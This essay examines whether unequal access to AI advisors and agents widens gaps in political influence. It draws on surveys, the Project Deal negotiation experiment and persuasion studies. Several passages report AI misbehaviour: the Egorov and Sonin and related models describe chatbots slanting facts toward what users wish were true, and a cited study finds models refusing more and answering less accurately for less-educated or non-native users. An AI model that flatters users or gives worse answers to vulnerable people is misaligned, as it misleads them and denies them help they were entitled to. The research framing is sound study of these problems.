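Income is more closely related to which AI product people use than to whether they pay for one. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed Americans in March and April 2026. According to TokenFeed, a news site that summarised the results, 80 per cent of weekly users of Anthropic's Claude lived in households earning over $100,000, compared with 64 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot and 56 per cent for ChatGPT. Around four in ten US households earn that much, so ChatGPT's users are somewhat richer than the country overall and Claude's are much richer.

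ChatGPT's personal plans in autumn 2026 show what extra money buys. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and on an earlier OpenAI price list. "Sol" is a larger model, "Luna" is a smaller one, and "Astra" powers the setting for the hardest tasks.

| Plan | US price per month | Models in ordinary chat | What else the plan adds |
|---|---|---|---|
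| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna, with one setting for longer thinking | Unlimited text chat, with separate limits on files and data analysis |
| Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna, with the same setting | Higher limits on uploads and images |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol, with two levels of longer thinking | Astra in separate tools for work and coding |
| Pro 100 | $100 | GPT-6 Sol at all levels, and Astra | A limited allowance of Astra |
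| Pro 200 | $200 | As Pro 100 | A larger allowance |
| Pro 500 | $500 | As Pro 100 | The largest allowance and the fastest mode |

Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) describes Luna as the smallest model in its family, but a smaller model need not give much worse advice. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions that call for factual detail. Responses with at least one factual error were about 62 per cent less common with Luna, the free model, than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68 per cent less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, then the paid model. The improvement from one generation to the next was about ten times the difference between free and paid. This is good evidence for the levelling view on basic accuracy, but weaker evidence about a contested hearing, where a long search through council records helps the homeowner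 more than avoiding mistakes does. Since that test, OpenAI has also begun moving paying users to GPT-6 while free users have stayed on Luna, so the difference in accuracy may have grown.

The same August update lets free ChatGPT users send unlimited text messages, subject to safeguards against abuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists separate caps on file uploads, data analysis and image creation, and says that advertisements may appear in some countries. The tenant could therefore ask about relocation rights all evening, and would face a limit only when she uploaded the developer's documents. She could paste in the ten pages that mattered as text if she knew which they were, but she needs help finding them.

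The amount of use a subscriber gets rises with price more predictably than accuracy does. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI limited spoken conversation to three hours a day for Plus subscribers and fifteen for subscribers paying $100 a month, and gave those paying $200 unlimited use. The fastest mode on the $500 plan uses up a subscriber's allowance at eight times the normal rate, so people who choose it get less use in total.

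More agents can help with hard problems because they try several approaches at once. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which performance on complex tasks improved as the number of agents grew, with larger gains on harder tasks. Several weaker agents can outperform one stronger agent if they use different models, prompts or tools. The tenant can imitate a little of this by asking three different free chatbots the same question, but she has to compare the answers herself, whereas the homeowner can have another agent do it.

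Paid plans increasingly include agents that can act. OpenAI's Dots, which Faisal describes as an always-on agent, became available to Plus users worldwide in December 2026. Sharp and colleagues expect the use of outside tools to be one of the two aspects of quality that matter most for inequality, along with intelligence, because it determines whether an agent can act or only advise. An advisor can tell the tenant that the council publishes its agenda on Thursdays, while an always-on agent could watch for the agenda, notice that the application had moved up a week and warn its user.

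### Employers and large organisations

Many people get their best AI advisor through a job. Ipsos (2026) asked 373 people who used AI for work how they got access to it. A third used a service from their employer, 11 per cent used both an employer's service and a personal one, and half relied on their own subscription or a free service. In a related survey, Epoch AI found that people with employer-paid subscriptions were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans, with those who paid for themselves in between. The homeowner could have an excellent advisor without being rich, if his employer lets him use the office account for a planning objection. Access through an employer depends on occupation as much as income, and people lose it when they leave the job.

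The developer's company pays for its thirty agents, and companies can spend much more than residents. Providers meter heavy use in *tokens*, the snippets of text that a model reads and produces. In the opinion article *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026) argues that the largest firms are first in line when tokens are scarce and will pay millions of dollars for them. He cites a Microsoft estimate that 80 per cent of the Fortune 500 use AI agents, and links to a Reuters report that the law firm Kirkland will spend $500 million on its own AI platform.

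Frazier contrasts such firms with Maria, an imaginary taqueria owner whose free chatbot cuts her off after five exchanges. ChatGPT no longer had that limit when he published in late August, because its free text chats had become unlimited that month. But unlimited chat would not give Maria a system that checks every clause of her lease against local case law while she cooks, and her landlord's lawyers might well have one. Frazier's figures cover what firms spend and use, not how much more persuasive the spending makes them before a judge or a council, and a firm may direct most of its agents at work unrelated to politics.

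### Restricted releases and open-weight models

The public cannot buy some models, at least at first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also offers two models named GPT-5.5 Rosalind only to selected enterprise customers.

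Such restrictions exclude homeowners as well as tenants, and so far they have kept the public out only briefly. By August, OpenAI was giving free users the smallest GPT-5.6 model. The concern for political equality is when the restrictions apply and who has access during them. If a government or a large company had a much stronger advisor for two months while a bill was going through a legislature, other citizens would get the same advisor too late to use it in the debate over that bill.

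Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit how far the public can fall behind. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. No company can withdraw a model people have already downloaded or raise its price, so a tenants' federation could build a service on one without fear of losing it.

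A short lag between the best models and open-weight ones matters less if the standard is a threshold of ability than if it is the gap between users. If the best advisor of September was good enough to explain a zoning notice and draft a sound objection, an open-weight model can do the same in December. But in a dispute over that notice, the property developer can use the best December model, and three months can make a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. Users also need more than the model itself. Sharp and colleagues point out that even when the weights are free, computing power, engineering skill and know-how are scarce, and better-resourced users have more of them. Using a company's hosted model avoids these burdens, but then the company controls updates and access.

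### The same advisor, different help

Suppose that the city gave everyone the same excellent advisor. Sharp and colleagues argue that people would still benefit unequally, because the benefits depend on what a user already knows, how she directs the system and how well she checks its work. Poorer users may also depend on it more. If the service goes down the night before the hearing, the homeowner can call a friend who is a lawyer, while the tenant may have nobody to call.

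How well an AI advisor serves people depends in large part on whether they know what to ask. Hall asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a US congressional election. It declined to recommend anyone, gave factual information about the election and offered to compare the parties with his values. He thinks this is better than what models did a year earlier, but he found that it repeated candidates' claims without checking them against voting records or donors. Users who already suspect that a candidate's promise is empty can ask for the voting record, but others will get a summary of the campaign's own material and may take it for an assessment.

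The advisor may also give different answers to people who ask the same thing, depending on what they would like to hear. Egorov and Sonin model an AI that knows more than the person it advises about some fact that matters to her decision. The AI's objective combines accuracy with the person's perceived welfare, which is roughly how well things seem to her to be going. If the objective were accuracy alone, the AI would report the fact. But telling her what she wishes were true raises her perceived welfare, so the AI's best message lies somewhere between the truth and what she would like to hear. A real chatbot could acquire such an objective if its developer trained it on users' ratings and users rated agreeable answers highly.

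How far the AI tilts its message depends on how much the message will move her. A simplified calculation, with invented numbers and a simpler set-up than a full economic model, brings this out. The tower will in fact lower local rents by 4 per cent. The tenant and her neighbour, a retired planner, both oppose it, and both would be happiest believing that it will raise rents by 6 per cent. The tenant has no idea about rents, so she starts at zero and gives the AI's message a weight of 0.8 in her final belief. The planner has seen many such schemes, starts by expecting a fall of 3 per cent, and gives the message a weight of only 0.2. The AI chooses the message that minimises the sum of two penalties, which are the squared distance between the message and the truth, and the squared distance between the person's final belief and the one she would like to hold. Writing *s* for the truth, *b* for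 the belief she would like, *p* for her starting belief and *k* for the weight she gives the AI, the best message is

m = (s + k(b − (1 − k)p)) / (1 + k²).

The planner's chatbot reports that rents will fall by about 2.2 per cent, while the tenant's reports that they will rise by about 0.5 per cent. Flattery works on the tenant, but it would achieve little with the planner, because her belief hardly moves, and it would still make her advice less accurate. The planner's chatbot also gives more informative advice. If the true fall were one point larger, the planner's figure would move by 0.96 of a point and the tenant's by only 0.61. In this sense, better-informed people receive advice that is both more informative and less slanted.

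Knowing about the flattery is only a partial defence. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a sophisticated person can filter out the predictable slant but still learns less than she would from a plain report, because the message depends less on the facts. Someone who underestimates the slant mistakes it for information, and people with different politics can drift further apart on questions of fact. Greater sophistication makes a person better at reading the AI's messages, but it can also make the messages worse. The distortion matters most when what someone hopes differs from what she expects, as with a tenant who hopes the tower is illegal but suspects it isn't. The AI has less reason to distort the facts for someone who already believes what she wants to believe.

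*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) sets out a related model in which advice usually brings people together. Two users lean in opposite directions, and the AI sees the same signal about the facts for both but shades its message towards each user's leaning. If both users correctly discount the shading, they move towards the common signal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they start 10 points apart and give the advice a weight of 0.4. With correct discounting, the gap closes by 4 points. If each underestimates the shading by 3 points, this adds back 2 × 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 points, so the gap closes by only 1.6. They would move apart only if each underestimated the shading by more than half the original gap.

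Both models rest on an assumption about what chatbots are designed to do, and developers can change that. OpenAI described its August update as an improvement to GPT-5.6 Sol, which free users do not have. The update tuned Sol to offer a correction where simple agreement would not be useful. If developers train flattery out of paid chatbots first, the people whom Egorov and Sonin expect to get the worst advice may also be using the chatbots that flatter most.

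### Whether answers depend on who is asking

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave three leading models of the time factual questions along with a short description of the person asking. The models were less accurate and refused more often when the description suggested weaker English, less schooling or an origin outside the United States. Few people describe themselves to a chatbot this way, but their spelling and earlier conversations may give similar clues. Companies have replaced those models several times since, so the result shows that unequal answers can happen but not how common they are now.

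A later MIT study of 16 million chatbot responses about an election found that the models' answers shifted, to varying degrees, when users said things such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" (Fortune, 2025). The researchers saw a conflict between responding helpfully to a user and staying neutral. A shift doesn't necessarily make an answer worse, since a tenant and a landlord who ask about the same zoning rule need to know different parts of it. To distinguish useful tailoring from a loss of quality, Egorov and Sonin suggest varying a user's stated preferences and stated beliefs separately and estimating from the answers how closely the AI tracks the facts. Researchers could run the same test with fluent and halting English.

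In an experiment in Japan, Hall and Sho Miyazaki found much less sensitivity to who the user was. In the last week before the general election of 8 February 2026, they created 36,300 synthetic voters who varied in gender, region and policy views, and asked AI models in Japanese which party each should support. Changing a voter's position on one policy moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved them by 0.5 to 7 points. A voting advisor ought to match voters to parties by their policy views. The synthetic voters did not vary in education or fluency, so the experiment does not settle the question that Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara raised.

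Stanford APARC, the university centre that summarised the study, reports that five models from three companies overwhelmingly directed voters with left-leaning views to the Japanese Communist Party. Hall notes that the party held roughly 0.9 per cent of the seats in the lower house, and that several other parties took similar positions on the issues in the test. He attributes the pattern to what the models could read, since the party publishes a daily newspaper that is free online, while Japan's main newspapers have been blocking the programs that collect text for AI companies. When the researchers asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models classified the major newspapers and broadcasters correctly but often labelled the Communist Party's site as independent journalism.

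A more expensive subscription would not have solved this, because Hall and Miyazaki found the same pattern when they repeated the basic experiment with the newest and most capable models. A voter who followed politics would have noticed that the chatbot had left out similar parties, but a voter who relied on the same chatbot alone might not have. The fault also affected voters unevenly by opinion, since it was voters on the left whose recommendations collapsed onto a single party.

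Other evidence suggests that ordinary users can learn a good deal from chatbots. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found in Britain that talking to an AI system raised people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet. They concluded that the move to chatbots may not increase belief in political misinformation. For someone in the tenant's position, a free chatbot that is no worse than an hour of searching, and quicker to use, is a real gain. However, the study compared the methods' average effects across all participants, so people like her could still have gained less than people like the homeowner.

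## When a gap in advice becomes a gap in influence

As the example of the developer and the tenant showed, someone with a worse advisor can still gain influence relative to an opponent with a better one. A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows when this happens. Each side in a dispute has an *argumentative strength*, and its share of influence is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Before AI, the homeowner has a strength of 4, because he writes well and knows how planning committees work, and the tenant has a strength of 1. He therefore has 80 per cent of the influence and she has 20 per cent. The table shows how AI advice could change this.

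| What AI advice does | Homeowner's strength | Tenant's strength | Shares of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | 4 | 1 | 80% and 20% |
| Adds 5 to each | 9 | 6 | 60% and 40% |
| Adds 5 to his and 2 to hers | 9 | 3 | 75% and 25% |
| Adds 20 to his and 2 to hers | 24 | 3 | 89% and 11% |
| Triples both | 12 | 3 | 80% and 20% |

When his advice adds 5 and hers adds 2, he has much the better advisor, yet the gap narrows, since 2 is a large gain for someone who started with 1. To find the point at which the gap starts to widen, write *a* and *b* for the original strengths of the stronger and weaker sides, and *g* and *h* for their gains. The stronger side's share rises when the ratio of strengths rises:

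(a + g) / (b + h) > a / b

Multiplying out gives ab + bg > ab + ah, and therefore

g / h > a / b.

The homeowner started with four times the tenant's strength, so the gap widens only if he gains more than four times as much as she does. It narrows if he gains 5 and she gains 2, a ratio of 2.5, and widens if he gains 20 and she gains 2, a ratio of 10. If advice triples both their strengths, he gains 8 and she gains 2, so he still has four times her strength. In general, the gap widens when the stronger side has the larger *percentage* gain.

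The economist Gordon Tullock used the same formula in 1980 to study contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize. In a common variation, the judge responds more sharply to differences, modelled here by squaring the strengths. The original shares are then 94 and 6 per cent, and gains of 5 and 2 change them to 90 and 10. These shares differ from those in the table, but the rule about widening still holds, because the larger of two ratios is still the larger after both are squared.

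If every councillor backs the stronger case, the homeowner wins whether his share of influence is 60 or 89 per cent, so his share is not the same as his chance of winning. The model also measures only the gap between him and the tenant. In the row where his share reaches 89 per cent, her own strength has still tripled, which may be enough to lift her out of what Bohman calls political poverty.

### Who gains more from the same AI

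Most early experiments found that AI helped weaker performers more, and Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarise several of them in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* ChatGPT improved the writing of 444 professionals, and those who had written worst without it gained most. Among 758 consultants, weaker performers improved by about 43 per cent with AI and stronger ones by 17 per cent. Among 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by 30 to 34 per cent for novices and less skilled agents. Leigh (2026) reports in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months'.

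These studies compared people in similar jobs, whose education and skills vary less than those of the general public. Cruces and colleagues therefore ran an experiment outside firms. In late 2025 they gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information, and asked for a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. They compared people who had completed more than half of a post-school degree with people who had less education, and let some participants in each group use an assistant running GPT-4.1.

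Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how spread out scores are). The AI assistant raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which cut the gap to 0.139. If only the more educated group had had the assistant, its lead would have grown to about 1.38 (0.548 + 0.834), two and a half times the original. If only the less educated group had had it, that group would have led by about 0.69, because the assistant raised scores on this task by more than the original gap between the groups.

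In the chat logs, the more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant better, which may explain why a gap remained. Cruces and colleagues also questioned everyone without AI immediately afterwards. Less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than less educated people who had not, but were still 0.2 standard deviations behind the more educated people who had used it. Heavy use of the assistant produced good replies even from people who made little effort, but answering well afterwards required effort as well. A tenant who reads out a speech that a chatbot wrote could do well at first, then struggle when a councillor asks her a question.

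### When the stronger side gains more

An experiment on debating had the opposite result. *When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) reports on a competition in spring 2023 in which 142 Spanish university students debated policy questions, such as rent control, one-on-one. After a first round without AI, a random half received twenty minutes of ChatGPT training and could use it to prepare. Three expert judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored a recording of each debate.

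ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference on average. But among students who had scored in the top half in the first round, those with ChatGPT scored 5.2 per cent more points than those without it, while students in the bottom half gained nothing overall. ChatGPT made the weaker students' presentation clearer but did little for their evidence, rhetoric or rebuttals. Roldán-Monés contrasts this with earlier studies of writing, programming and law examinations, in which AI had helped weaker performers more. He suggests that people can copy a good answer into a written task, but in a live exchange they have to choose what to use and adapt it to an opponent.

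This experiment resembles a council hearing more closely than the others do, but it was small, fewer than half the students had used ChatGPT before, and today's models are far better. A better model could spend an hour rehearsing rebuttals with a weak debater, but it still could not speak for her when an unexpected question came up.

Running a business also takes judgement that people cannot simply copy. In a field experiment that Cruces and colleagues describe, AI advice had no significant average effect on small businesses in Kenya, because owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a research review, attributes the difference to which advice the owners followed. The stronger owners were more likely to act on suggestions specific to their business, and the weaker ones on generic recommendations.

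*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI materials in a university course, offers a way to reconcile the findings. AI narrowed gaps when it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or when its output was reliably good for the task. It widened gaps or did harm when users had to judge which output to accept. By this account, the tenant should gain a lot from an explanation of the zoning notice but less from a list of fifteen possible objections, because she has three minutes to speak and must judge which two will persuade the council.

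Skill with AI can also create a new division. In the experiment behind *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), students with high grades gained no more from AI than other students. Novices gained more than students who already knew the subject, but only if they were good at working with AI. A self-taught tenant who uses a chatbot every day might outdo a homeowner with a law degree who has barely tried one.

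The effect can also change direction as AI improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) models workers who need two complementary skills, one of which AI takes over. Weaker workers adopt AI first, which narrows the gap. Once AI outperforms the stronger workers at that skill, everyone uses it, and who does best depends on the other skill.

A simple formula for a hearing illustrates this. Let *d* be the quality of a resident's written case and *s* her skill at answering questions. Let her strength be ds / (d + s), so that excellence at one does little to make up for weakness at the other, and let her influence be proportional to her strength. The tenant scores 2 for writing and 3 for answering, and the homeowner scores 6 for both. Without AI, their strengths are 1.2 and 3, so he has 71 per cent of the influence. An AI that drafts at level 6 helps only her and cuts his share to 60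 per cent. An AI that drafts at level 12 helps both, but him more, and his share rises to 62.5 per cent. With perfect drafting for everyone, his share would approach 67 per cent, which reflects only his advantage in answering questions. The tenant would still be better off than without AI, unless a future advisor could also help the homeowner, but not her, answer questions.

Evidence on new businesses suggests that AI changes who takes part more than who succeeds most. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) used registration records for over 12.8 million new Chinese firms and found that start-ups rose substantially after ChatGPT's release. Small and first-time founders drove the entire rise, which was concentrated in regions where people already had relevant AI skills. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) likewise found more people founding companies alone,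 while the most successful ventures still came mainly from teams. If public argument works the same way, AI would bring more tenants to a hearing on a proposed development, but the developer's team would still win most of the time.

### Project Deal

In all these experiments, people either had the same AI or none. The most direct evidence about unequal AI comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents of different quality traded real goods on people's behalf.

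Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025 and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the office messaging system without consulting the employees.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Nobody knew about the difference in models, or which version would count, until after a survey. The version that counted was one in which everyone had Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

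The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the difference that the stronger model made.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that an item on offer sold | About 7 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a 7-point scale | 0.22 higher, but not statistically significant |
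| Fairness rating, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth roughly an eighth of the price to either a seller or a buyer. One participant's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for $24.18 on average and to other Opus agents for $18.63. Anthropic cautions that its estimates of the price advantage may be too high, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

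The model mattered much more than the instructions. Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not sell significantly more or pay less, and they did not get better sale prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics did affect their agents' performance.

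People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice, and rated their deals practically as fair as people with Opus did. The survey also showed participants the goods they would have bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. If people had chosen by tossing a coin, the split would have been at least that uneven about a third of the time.

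Some of those 11 may have been right to prefer Haiku's result. A person may care more about getting a particular lamp than about saving $2, and 28 people are too few to detect a small difference in satisfaction. But the participants could compare four outcomes side by side, which nobody in politics can do. The tenant attends one hearing and never learns what the council would have decided if she had used the homeowner's advisor. If she loses, she may reasonably conclude that he had the stronger case. Citizens' complaints would therefore be a poor way for a government to learn whether unequal advice was affecting its decisions.

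### Other negotiations between agents

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found similar differences in simulated supply-chain deals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini earned only $680 when they swapped roles. Results also differed between companies' best models. In direct negotiations, Google's Gemini 3 Pro earned $843 as a seller and GPT-5.2 earned $711, partly because some companies' models tend to favour buyers. A user could therefore lose money because of her agent's disposition, even if it scored as well as its rival on intelligence tests.

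Agents may also waste an advantage that their users had. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested AI negotiators when one side had a good alternative to a deal or was able to wait. The models largely ignored these advantages. Weak sellers still opened with extremely high prices, and the models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. This could help a tenant negotiating with the agent of a landlord who has a queue of other applicants. But the models in that study are now more than a generation old, and a developer that loses money this way has good reason to use a better agent or take over the negotiation itself.

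Results like these apply most directly to political bargaining. If agents for the developer and the tenants' association negotiated relocation payments, the situation would resemble Project Deal, since every extra dollar for one side is a dollar less for the other. The tenants might do worse than the employees did, because they cannot keep their flats if the council approves the tower, while an employee could keep her snowboard if the offers were too low.

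A hearing is different because the councillors decide, rather than the two sides. They can ask questions, consult their own staff, and discount a submission that is polished but has little substance. The dispute is also partly factual. Whether the relocation scheme covers all sixty flats has a correct answer, while the price of the folding bicycle did not. If the tenant shows that the scheme covers only forty-eight, a better advisor on the other side cannot change that number, although it may find ways to draw attention away from it. Whether more capable models are more persuasive and whether AI helps people win in court are separate questions that Project Deal did not test.

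### The case that AI narrows the gap

In *Power to the laypeople!* (2026), the economist Lionel Page gives one reason to expect AI to level influence. He uses the term *intellectual market power* for the attention and influence that experts gain because their audience cannot easily check what they say. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment on the basis of badly flawed studies and dismissed critics by pointing to his own credentials. Hardly anyone outside his field could assess his claims in 2020, but today anyone with a phone can ask an AI to do it. Similarly, a planning consultant who tells the council that "the modelling is very technical" would find it harder to put off a tenant who had asked a chatbot about it.

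In the share model, this kind of advice adds to the tenant's strength and removes the part of the homeowner's strength that came from her inability to check his claims. If 1 of his 4 points is this unearned authority, and her advisor removes it while adding 2 points to her own strength, each ends up with 3.

Page (2026), in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, extends the argument to consumers. Firms profit from tedious procedures and contracts that almost nobody reads. In one study of 48,154 visitors to software companies' sites, only one or two in a thousand potential buyers opened the licence agreement for at least a second. An AI agent can read everything without getting bored. Governments also have long documents and tedious procedures, and people with the least time tend to deal with them least successfully.

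Page's optimism about politics depends on each person's AI serving that person's interests, and on competition and transparency limiting how far AI companies can slant its content. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* adds that agents could give ordinary people help that now comes mainly from lawyers, consultants and personal assistants, but only if online platforms do not block the agents. Many platforms forbid automated access in their terms of service.

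In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could change how conflicts are settled as well as how strong each side is. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people could settle many conflicts through private bargains if bargaining cost little. Finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them has usually cost too much, so governments have decided instead. Krier thinks AI agents could cut these costs so far that, if a factory proposed to increase its emissions, ten thousand residents could form a bargaining coalition almost instantly.

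He applies this to a developer who wants to put up an ugly building. The developer's agent would have to find a price the homeowners would accept, instead of lobbying the planning authority. Each homeowner would privately enter the lowest payment they would take, and software would combine these into a single offer from the group. The building would go ahead only if the developer valued it more than the homeowners valued the existing neighbourhood.

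The example leaves out tenants. If homeowners have the right to refuse a building and tenants do not, the homeowner is paid to accept it while the tenant has to leave. Krier accepts that the initial allocation of rights affects who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs the money. He leaves that allocation to democratic politics, and also wants some community decisions to give each person equal weight regardless of wealth. But democratic politics includes the council hearing, where people use their advisors to influence what rights everyone will have.

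### The case that AI widens the gap

Sharp and colleagues grant much of this. They cite Krier's proposal as an example of how agents could help people coordinate, and accept that a good-enough tier may serve most basic needs. But they doubt that the early experiments predict what autonomous agents will do. In those studies, novices caught up with veterans while using an AI tool themselves. An agent that carries out a whole project with little human involvement depends less on its user's skill, and its owner's budget may matter more. They expect broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses.

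Krier's main reply to the worry about inequality is that computing gets cheap quickly. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anybody else's, and says that legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies tomorrow. In the short run, he would have governments or charities pay for basic agents for people who cannot afford them.

The phone comparison works for quality but badly for quantity. A billionaire gains nothing from owning a thousand phones, because he can only make one call at a time, but he can put a thousand agents to work at once. Falling prices also help both sides. If the cost of an agent drops by nine-tenths, the tenant can run one for almost nothing and the developer can run ten times as many for the same money. A reader who commented on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute suggested that a world of contracts for everything might still favour people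 with better agents, and that agents could vary in ability much more than humans do. Another reader objected that some obstacles are useful, because the trouble people take to overcome them shows how much they care. When a tenant had to write a letter by hand, a councillor could infer from her effort that she cared about the issue.

AI could also narrow the gap between citizens while widening the gap between citizens and organisations. Leigh describes a parallel in the economy, where pay may become more equal among workers while automation raises the income of people who own capital. If the share model includes a developer with a strength of 15, alongside the homeowner with 4 and the tenant with 1, their shares of influence are 75, 20 and 5 per cent. If AI then adds 5 to each resident's strength and multiplies the developer's by nine, the shares become 90, 6 and 4 per cent. The homeowner's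 lead over the tenant falls from 15 percentage points to 2, but both have lost influence. A study that compared only the two residents would find a levelling effect.

Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly extra agents stop being useful. A single rezoning case raises a limited number of relevant points. If there are twenty, a free chatbot might find twelve and thirty premium agents nineteen, so the developer gains more, but not nearly enough to outweigh the tenant's low starting point. This favours Page and Krier. In a contest that lasts for years, such as a campaign to rewrite the zoning code, each side can keep producing new evidence and answering the other's, so extra agents may stay useful for a long time. This favours Sharp and colleagues, who also warn that harm from unequal agents can build up through many small disadvantages, none of them a clear wrong.

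Researchers could test this by staging mock hearings, randomly giving each side no advisor, a free one, or a team of paid ones, and asking experienced councillors to decide. Varying the length of the dispute would show whether the better-equipped side's advantage grows with time. The researchers would also need to ask the losers whether they thought the hearing was fair, and check whether their answers varied with the advisors they had.

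## Persuading other citizens

If opponents of the tower collected enough signatures to force a referendum, the two sides would have to persuade thousands of voters instead of nine councillors. The developer's campaign could run a chatbot that debates voters by text message. The tenant could use her own chatbot to make a better case to her neighbours, and voters could ask a chatbot whether a leaflet is true. Researchers have run large experiments on AI that argues with voters and several experiments on what people learn from chatbots, but few on AI that helps a citizen argue.

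### How an AI changes minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, three studies covering 707 political issues with tens of thousands of adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging messages for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models, which was instructed to win them over to one side. The persuasive conversations moved participants an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

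The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies, and telling it to argue with facts and evidence worked best. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a voter's views at length before arguing, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

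Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including the best tenth of 1,154 competitors in a persuasion tournament, 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. These experts competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The listeners, again British adults, did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group shifted listeners' views on policy questions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

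| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to have come from its writing speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead disappeared.

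These effects had mostly faded by September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Effects also faded in an experiment in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

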